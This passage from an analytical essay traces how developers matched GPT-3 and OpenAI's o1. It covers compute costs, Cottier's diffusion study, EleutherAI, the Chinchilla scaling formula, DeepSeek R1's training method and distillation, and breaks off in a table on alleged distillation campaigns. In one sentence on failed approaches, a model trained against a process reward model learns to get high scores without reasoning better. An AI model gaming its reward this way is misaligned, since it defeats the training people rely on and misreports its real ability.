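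BigScience used a lot of its French grant on learning how to train the model, including on mistakes. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only 37 per cent of the project's carbon emissions from computing. Smaller models, tests and other work caused the rest.

One reply to the sceptic is that most of what held the public teams back was ordinary facts, which they soon published. By the end of 2022 anyone could read that float16 was dangerous at this scale, how widely to spread the initial parameters, and how much the extra layer hurt performance. A new team could apply all three in an afternoon, although the first two had set BigScience back by months. The reply therefore holds for later teams but not for the first ones.

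The reply is weakest on data. Launay (2022), one of the design study's supervisors, told a French computing conference that building a dataset was "more akin to magic" and called for principled methods. He also warned that secret datasets could shut researchers out. OpenAI's advantage may have been a tacit feel for good text or an unpublished recipe. The public models can't show which it was, because their developers had access to neither the recipe nor the people using it.

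### What open records made possible

BigScience released its code, its notes and nearly half of the 498 datasets in its collection. In Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, the project also offered copies of the model from different stages of training, so anyone could examine how BLOOM developed as well as the finished model.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, later went further and began releasing a family of models called OLMo with all the training text, code and logs. *OLMo* (2024) names BLOOM and a set of models called Pythia as the most open earlier efforts. The first OLMo models had at most 7 billion parameters and trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) described models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and attributed their improvement to more stable training,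 better data late in the run and newer methods of further training.

By December 2025 these open projects were competing with models much newer than GPT-3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its 32-billion-parameter base model beat other fully open models by more than ten points in mathematics and programming, and came within a few points of strong open-weight models whose developers kept their data secret. On questions that require a written answer, it was slightly behind Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 still trailed the best open-weight models of its size in mathematics and programming.

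A public recipe can therefore produce results close to those of secret ones, at least when the comparison is with open-weight models of moderate size. Both better knowledge and more compute contributed. If the largest OLMo 2 model saw all 6 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times GPT-3's compute. The organisations behind these models had the published lessons and far more computing power than the French grant had bought.

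The records have not made training routine either. Marin, another fully open project, published a log of its 32-billion-parameter run. The team had already trained an 8-billion-parameter model about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1, and it borrowed a method from OLMo 2 for skipping suspicious updates. It also tried tighter gradient clipping and several other remedies, none of which made much difference. The loss then spiked and did not return to its earlier level.

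## The developers that matched GPT-3, and what held the others back

Meta and BigScience left unusually full records, but most of the developers that reached GPT-3's level finished before them and weren't trying to copy GPT-3. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces these models through their papers and conversations with people who knew the projects. All the developers in the study had seen the same OpenAI paper but differed in money, skill and interest, so comparing them helps show which of these mattered.

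Cottier looked for models that predict text, use all their parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, another part of the study, he acknowledges that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, because a developer can waste any amount of it. By September 2022 he had found thirteen such models, including GPT-3. The table lists the main model from each later developer and adds GPT-NeoX-20B, which fell below the compute threshold. Many of the dates are his estimates, and the comparisons with GPT-3 are his judgements.

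| Model | Developer | Parameters | Finished | Months after GPT-3's paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | about May 2021 | 12 | Uncertain |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | about June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | about July 2021 | 14 | Better |
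| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | about July 2021 | 14 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | about September 2021 | 16 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | about November 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | 20 | Similar (later doubted) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | 20 | Worse |
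| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | 26 | Similar (later doubted) |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 130 billion | by August 2022 | 27 | Probably better |

Within eighteen months, six developers had probably matched GPT-3 and a seventh may have. The hardest case for sceptics of the demonstration effect to explain is AI21 Labs, a start-up that had reportedly raised $34.5 million and spent a few million of it on training. It could read OpenAI's published settings, so it had more to go on than the news that GPT-3 worked. But in about a year it either worked out what OpenAI's engineers knew and had not published, hired someone who knew it, or managed without it.

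None of the seven set out to replicate GPT-3. They built larger models, or models for other languages, partly because a copy attracts less attention than something new. Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as the only successful replication, since it scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across fourteen tests. He later wrote that he probably would not class it as a success if he were starting again. By his later judgement, both explicit attempts at replication in his study failed, while several developers matched GPT-3 without trying to copy it. The failed replications are therefore a poor guide to how hard it was to match GPT-3's capability.

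Nearly all the successful developers were rich or had a rich backer. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with an AI research programme and more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or state body.

### Why DeepMind was quick and Google slow

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, using about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. DeepMind had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 was published, which helps explain how it could train Gopher within about seven months of publication. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that the scaling work began soon after he joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was therefore already a close rival when GPT-3 appeared, and at least one person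 there had inside knowledge of OpenAI.

The seven-month gap also depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI delayed publishing its paper, and Cottier guesses that it had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put GPT-3 about fourteen months ahead of Gopher. DeepMind then waited a year to publish Gopher, so the publication dates are nineteen months apart.

Google finished PaLM eleven months after DeepMind finished Gopher. Rethink Priorities reports that both companies already had the necessary engineering, data and computing power well within reach, but lacked the insight that larger language models would be so useful. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but that she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Cottier concluded that attention to a result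 matters as much as its publication. OpenAI had given scaling the most attention, DeepMind somewhat less, and Google less still.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It is largely two people's recollections and the order in which the companies finished, and that order is what Cottier was trying to explain. Google's PaLM was also a much bigger project than GPT-3. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute, and Google must have spent some of the eighteen months preparing for that. Google had trained a 137-billion-parameter model by September 2021, though it was probably weaker than GPT-3. Even so, a shortage of chips or engineers can hardly explain why Google finished after a start-up, since it had more of both than almost anyone else.

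If Google was slow mainly because it lacked interest, it spent most of the delay deciding whether to build a similar model, and evidently not everyone found the GPT-3 paper convincing at first.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Volunteers founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). They were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and they organised everything on Discord, a chat service. They trained models with 1.3, 2.7 and then 6 billion parameters before training GPT-NeoX-20B.

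The last run was small by the companies' standards. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report using 96 A100 chips for 1,830 hours. They trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or some 470 billion in all, which comes to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 18 per cent of GPT-3's compute. Cottier gives 5.0 × 10²² in one place and 9.3 × 10²² in another, where he mistakenly describes the figure as roughly three times GPT-3's compute rather than about a third of it.

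The model's performance was between that of OpenAI's middle-sized and largest versions of GPT-3. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, it scored 72 per cent against the largest version's 75. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 26 per cent against 41.

The group may have stopped because it had reached its limits. Google had lent it chips through a free research programme, but too few for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware, then provided the 96 chips free, but the company had a limited budget and chips were scarce. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. He later put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40 to 50 per cent. In one part of his study, Cottier thought this too confident and put the chance only at "more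 than 20%", but in another part he gave much the same claim a 65 per cent chance.

Phang and colleagues also found it hard to keep volunteers committed. People who were keen at first drifted away or delivered their work late. A shortage of compute made mistakes harder to correct. An oversight in the code gave each layer of the model two separate normalisation steps instead of the one shared step the team had intended, and by the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake had done no harm, but the team could not have known that beforehand.

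The other explanation is that EleutherAI chose not to build a model of GPT-3's size. Black and colleagues defended releasing their model on the grounds that it would add little to the race for more capable systems, because the leading laboratories already had stronger ones. They said that this argument depended on the circumstances of the release and urged other developers to think carefully about theirs. They could not have defended the release of a frontier model in the same way. The volunteers had also become interested in how models work internally, image generation and training on human feedback. By July 2022 Meta and BigScience had released models of GPT-3's size, so there was no longer a need for EleutherAI to supply one. Stella Biderman, a leader of the GPT-NeoX project, had also worked on BigScience's model, BLOOM.

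The limits better explain the size of the model that EleutherAI finished in January 2022, since 96 chips would have needed more than a year at the same speed to do GPT-3's training. The group may have chosen not to build a larger successor, but this is an inference from what it wrote and did, as neither paper announces a decision to stop.

### How much money skill can save

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta had spent. He thought each range in the table was 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

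| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He counted the core teams from the papers' contribution lists. The totals are less certain than the figures for the final runs, because he got them by assuming that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run.

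The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, which had a theoretical maximum of 125 trillion operations a second. Meta's A100s could do 312 trillion and rented for a similar price, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. Meta also reported getting 47 per cent of the maximum from its chips, against 21 per cent for GPT-3, which would account for a further factor of 2.2. Cottier doubts that developers all measure this the same way, and Meta's figure seems to include repeated work. Still, a good part of the saving probably came from using the chips better, through shared software and larger memory as well as skill.

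Cottier built a simple model of a project's budget to see how far skill can replace money. It starts with *Q*, the number of operations in the final run, which is 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3. In 2022 Google rented out an A100 chip for $2.93 an hour. At full speed the chip would do about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a quadrillion operations (10¹⁵) cost about $0.0026. A team that could run its chips at full speed and get everything right the first time would pay about $820,000 to train GPT-3.

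No team manages this. Let *U* be utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the team gets out of them. Halving *U* doubles the hours it must pay for, so the model divides by *U*. Let *F* be the fraction of the rental list price that the team really pays, which is lower for a customer that commits itself for a year and lower still for one that owns its chips. (Cottier calls this *D*, but *D* already stands for tokens.) Finally, let *K* be the project's whole compute divided by the compute of the final run. Then:

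budget = *K* × *Q* × rental price × *F* / *U*

Cottier's examples put different teams into this formula.

| | Leading laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Small, less experienced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, *U* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fraction of list price, *F* | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Total compute ÷ final run, *K* | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of replicating GPT-3 | $1.0 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |

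Skill and money can substitute for each other. A team with $1 million has to own its chips, run them at half their theoretical speed and spend no more on trials than on the final run. A team with $10 million can rent chips, run them at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed and use four-fifths of its compute on learning and mistakes.

Cottier calls *U* / (*K* × *F*) a "talent factor", but *F* has little to do with talent. The small team pays about 8.8 times as much as the leading laboratory. Poorer utilisation multiplies its bill by 1.7 and extra trials multiply it by 2.5, or about 4.2 together. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from not owning chips, which money can fix but experience can't. In these examples, then, the difference in skill is equivalent to about a fourfold difference in budget, which is substantial but would not stop a large company.

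Rethink Priorities derives two rough thresholds from this. With about $2 million for compute (range $0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), a team of four with two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion parameters could have done it. Cottier was 70 per cent confident in the broad implications of the model behind these thresholds, allowing for a factor of two either way.

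The formula fits real projects fairly well, but amateurs did better than he assumed. EleutherAI spent 920 hours on testing and other preparation in addition to 1,830 hours of training, so its *K* was only 1.5. Meta's was about 2, and BigScience's was about 2.7 if carbon emissions are a fair guide to compute. EleutherAI's utilisation was about 0.29, counting only useful operations. A team that did equally well at GPT-3's scale would have needed $4.3 million at list prices.

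But EleutherAI had practised on smaller models for a year, so its *K* leaves out much of the effort that went into learning. Biderman told Cottier that the team had also talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it "probably got a bit lucky". Training a model nearly nine times larger would have caused faults that never appeared on 96 chips. The BLOOM team ran into such faults when it first used all its machines together.

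### How one formula cut the compute by two-thirds

All these sums assume that a rival trains a model of GPT-3's size on as much text as OpenAI used. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better plan along with a model called Chinchilla. After training many models of different sizes, its researchers fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second shrinks with more parameters, *N*, and the third with more training tokens, *D*. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, which gives a loss of 2.00. OpenAI had therefore trained a very large model on too little text.

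Cottier found that about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would reach the same predicted loss with the least compute. The second term rises to 0.14, the third falls to 0.17, and the loss is again 2.00. The compute is 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. He estimated that such a run would cost $0.29 million on a developer's own chips, or $0.96 million at cloud prices.

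A smaller model also needs less engineering, because the software has to divide it among fewer chips. Anyone could apply the formula in an afternoon, yet it saved almost as much compute as the fourfold difference in skill between Cottier's best and worst teams. It was explicit knowledge that DeepMind had found by running a large set of experiments. Hardly anyone else could have used it before it was published, so it doesn't help explain who succeeded by early 2022.

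Models with equal loss can differ in ability. The same formula predicts a loss of 2.04 for GPT-NeoX-20B, only slightly worse than GPT-3's, but it scored fifteen percentage points lower on TriviaQA. The two were trained on different text, and a smaller model may also be able to store fewer facts. The cheaper plan also needs four times as many tokens, so it reduces the need for chips but increases the need for data.

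Cottier thought that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could probably match GPT-3 if it collected enough text. If GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, as he reported, EleutherAI had already used nearly enough compute. But based on the numbers in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, it would have needed almost twice as much compute as it used for that model, which a generous sponsor could still provide.

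### Was compute the main barrier?

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. He estimated that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Getting the raw text cost even less than salaries. By his account, EleutherAI had a good team but stopped short of matching GPT-3, while the developers that succeeded could all spend millions.

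The ratio of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks. Salaries measure what a project pays the engineers it has, so they don't reflect the shortage at a company that can't find such engineers at any price. Cottier acknowledges this problem. His other example of a developer short of compute is also ambiguous. The Chinese company Huawei and its partners gave their model PanGu-alpha 207 billion parameters but trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, using roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. They may have run out of money or of time, or met a fault they could not fix, and Cottier thought these explanations about equally likely.

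A lack of compute also doesn't explain why so few rich organisations tried. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies and most states could have afforded a model like GPT-3, but only about ten developers built one in two years. Most of the others presumably saw no reason to, and some may have lacked the people. His conclusion holds best for universities and volunteers, who wanted such a model but could not afford one without a sponsor. By his own account, compute was not a barrier for Google.

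### What publicity added

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the spread of these models, ahead of sponsored compute and open software. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper, and for six weeks after it appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at one or two per cent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the model posted examples on Twitter of the code it could write. As a share of all searches, interest was highest in China, followed by South Korea, and several of the next models came from those two countries. This is consistent with Cottier's ranking of publicity but does not prove it.

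How much time the news saved is harder to say. Cottier first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than the field expected, and he combined three answers. The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level 25 months later than OpenAI did. The most ambitious models often used ten times as much compute as the trend, and allowing for this cut the gap to 2 months. One researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. He gave the three answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

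0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

After considering his interviews, he lowered this estimate to a best guess that GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He chose the weights himself, and other weights could easily give an answer of two months or twelve. He also could not separate the effect of the news from that of the paper or of gossip between laboratories.

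The GPT-3 paper's technical details may have helped replicators less than the news that the model worked. Cottier guessed that publishing all of a model's training settings saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its compute (range 1 to 20 per cent). Black and colleagues went further. They thought that the most important knowledge driving the field was "the knowledge that scaling LLMs was possible in the first place", and that many teams could work out the rest. This is close to Wiener's claim about the bomb. Black and colleagues had tried to build such a model themselves, and their difficulty had been getting enough chips. But they were also defending the release of their own model, and the belief that the details matter little supported their case.

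After GPT-3's release, Gwern argued in *Scaling Hypothesis* that few organisations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race, because the idea that larger models would keep improving was too unpopular. Within two years, about ten developers had made that change. His prediction was still understandable, since even an organisation as able as Google was slow to act on the same result.

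### The forecast for 2024

Cottier also made a forecast that tests his view of skill. He reasoned that cutting the cost threefold would let about ten times as many developers afford a model like GPT-3, because far more organisations have small budgets than large ones. Roughly ten had succeeded by August 2022, which suggested about 100 more by August 2024. He then reduced the figure to 20 because he expected many of them to lack the talent.

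The forecast of twenty was almost certainly too low. *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2024, listed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. That list can't be compared directly with the forecast, because it includes several models from the same developers and some that don't produce text. Among the newcomers, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The figures that MosaicML, Bloomberg, Stability AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI, Baichuan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published for their models also put them over the threshold. Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, Inflection, Amazon and Tencent published less, but they are very unlikely to have used less compute. Even without a systematic search, this gives fifteen newcomers.

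Cottier may have overestimated how scarce the skill was, or how long it would stay scarce while developers shared their training code. OpenAI also provided a new demonstration when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its popularity gave companies a commercial reason to try to build similar models, which GPT-3 had not done. A forecast based only on costs and talent would not have accounted for this.

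By the summer of 2024, the threshold of 10²³ FLOP was low, since it was roughly the scale of GPT-3, released in 2020. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

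## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1, and training on a rival's outputs

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of its method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming contests. The first rival to GPT-3 took about seven months to appear, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and settings. DeepSeek took four months without such a paper to follow, which makes R1 the strongest case against the sceptic.

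### What OpenAI revealed about o1

Before answering, o1 writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can correct a mistake or try another approach. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had taught the model to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

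OpenAI also charted o1's results on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also as it let the model think for longer. With one attempt at each problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9 per cent and o1 solved 74 per cent. So a rival could learn that this type of training worked, that more of it improved results, and roughly how much there was to gain. OpenAI also published sample chains of thought for several difficult problems.

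OpenAI did not disclose o1's learning algorithm, the training problems, how it rewarded answers or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

DeepSeek therefore knew more than the fact that OpenAI had succeeded, but much less than it needed to reproduce the work. *o1: A Technical Primer* repeats the researcher Rush's view that outsiders could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement. Their reconstructions differed, however. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step solutions written by people. A rival that believed this might have spent months paying mathematicians to write such solutions.

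### Rewarding answers that a program can check

DeepSeek found that it did not need such solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had so far trained only to predict text. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

They first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. A correct mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model could earn a second reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but nobody showed it how to reason.

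The learning algorithm is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each problem the model writes 16 answers, and the software scores each answer against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. The software then makes every token in the right answers somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If only one answer in 16 is right, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if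 the base model already sometimes solves some of the problems.

The software keeps the training stable by limiting how much one update can change the probability of an answer and by penalising the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a small model, PPO did much worse with the default setting in most open-source software, but nearly as well once they tuned that setting. A rival could easily have tried PPO with the default and concluded that the whole approach didn't work. Like the number format that ruined BigScience's first large model, this detail took time to discover but can be written down in one line.

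R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its chains of thought became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, because answers that included some checking were more often right.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team collected some of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them clearly, and trained V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples. They then applied more reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning for reasoning and general helpfulness.

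The table compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, contest mathematics, % | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces, programming contests, rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems, % | 63.4 | 65.9 |
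| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science, % | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code, % | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions, % | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on the kinds of problem it was trained on but was well behind on factual knowledge. It also solved 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, against 80 per cent for o1. Those problems appeared after R1 was trained, so it had not simply memorised old contest answers.

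### The approaches that failed

Before finding this recipe, DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, and the model being trained tended to learn how to get high scores without reasoning better. OpenAI's researchers had published work on this kind of training in 2023, so published research had led DeepSeek to a method that didn't work well for it.

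The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs used to explore possible moves. A Go player chooses among at most a few hundred legal moves, but a language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways. When the team limited the search, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on another model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was hard to train.

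Even the successful method failed on small base models. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The gains appeared at 32 billion parameters and above. But the team later got a useful gain from Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specially trained for mathematics, so size was not the only factor. A university group that tested the idea on a small general model might reasonably have given up.

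Guo and colleagues say that their failures with process rewards and tree search do not prove that these methods can never work. The failures show that several methods were still plausible after o1's announcement. DeepSeek had to find out for itself which one worked, and it did so quickly.

### Why this copy was so quick

Training V3-Base, the part of R1 that took the most compute, was already nearly finished when OpenAI announced o1. Its training text ran up to July 2024, two months before the announcement, so DeepSeek was clearly preparing a large base model anyway. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, counting only active parameters, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse, because it lacked many of DeepSeek's design improvements. DeepSeek's engineers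 were therefore already very good at training language models.

DeepSeek's researchers had also worked on teaching models mathematics. Lockwood's notes on DeepSeek-R1 trace GRPO to a paper they published in February 2024, seven months before o1. Outsiders don't know when the experiments that led to R1 began, so they can't tell how much of the work OpenAI's announcement prompted. The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to put its largest model and many more chips into research it was already pursuing. If so, the demonstration mainly affected the decision to scale up, as GPT-3 had at DeepMind.

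Trial and error was much cheaper than it had been for the teams copying GPT-3. R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 chips. Including the later stages, R1 used 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out the base model, salaries and earlier experiments, such as a trial on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Still, a failed full-scale attempt would have set DeepSeek back about a week, whereas Meta's run for OPT-175B had occupied its chips for two months. Shorter runs also help a team acquire judgement faster, because it can try again sooner.

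In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the later training. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance with a tenth of the compute. But most of that compute went into the base models, so the ratio does not show that DeepSeek had a more efficient way of teaching a model to reason.

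Alibaba, like DeepSeek, followed o1 quickly. Before the end of 2024 it released QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September, had solved 45 per cent. Epoch AI counts several laboratories that followed o1 within months, and suggests a "four minute mile" effect, where one success leads others to put effort into the same goal. It also gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information.

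A sceptic can fairly answer that DeepSeek and Alibaba already had the tacit knowledge they needed, since both had trained large models before and neither had to build up a team after seeing o1. R1 is therefore limited evidence about what a newcomer could do. But the sceptic's argument was supposed to apply to capable rivals too, and OpenAI's secrecy about o1 protected its lead over them for only a few months.

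### Copying the answers instead of the method

A rival may also be able to avoid working out the method by using distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains another model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The developer needs no access to the teacher's code, training text or engineers, and the student can acquire a skill that the developer would not otherwise know how to teach it.

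Researchers began training models on o1's outputs almost at once. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, but the answers users could see were still useful.

DeepSeek's paper contains a better test, because the developers controlled both the teacher and the students. They trained several smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples they had used for R1. The results below are for four of Alibaba's Qwen models.

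| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024, % | MATH-500, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came fairly close to R1's performance, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached only 47 per cent on AIME. Training on R1's solutions therefore improved a small model much more than reinforcement learning did.

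Distillation also took very little compute. The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student model was trained on them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, around a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This figure excludes the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model. Distillation therefore still depended on a large training run, but it saved the developer from having to discover how to make the model reason.

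### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI compared the distilled models with others that had taken more compute to train. On mathematics, distillation seemed to reduce the compute needed for the base model by a factor of a hundred or more. On GPQA's science questions, the reduction was only several-fold. The difference suggests that an estimate based on one test could be badly wrong.

Savings were smaller in broader comparisons. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used a sixth as many tokens as comparable models, but its training included only some distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the full models the company distils them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this patchy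 evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities.

One limit is the size of the student. The smallest Qwen model scored less than half as much as R1 on AIME, and Epoch AI would be surprised if any student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The skills a student learns can also be narrow. The same Qwen model, which could run on a phone, beat GPT-4o on MATH-500 by 84 per cent to 75, but it solved 17 per cent of the problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o.

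Imitation probably cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, and this is the most important limit for the sceptic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. A model trained only to copy a teacher sees the teacher's mistakes and recoveries, and may not learn to recover from its own. Guo and colleagues likewise think that going beyond present abilities may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company that wants to lead must still build the training problems, checking programs and software, and learn to run them.

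### The accusations of 2026

American companies usually forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train a competing model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of what it called the largest such campaign against it. The letter covered only the six weeks from 22 April to 5 June.

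| Company | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model | What Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
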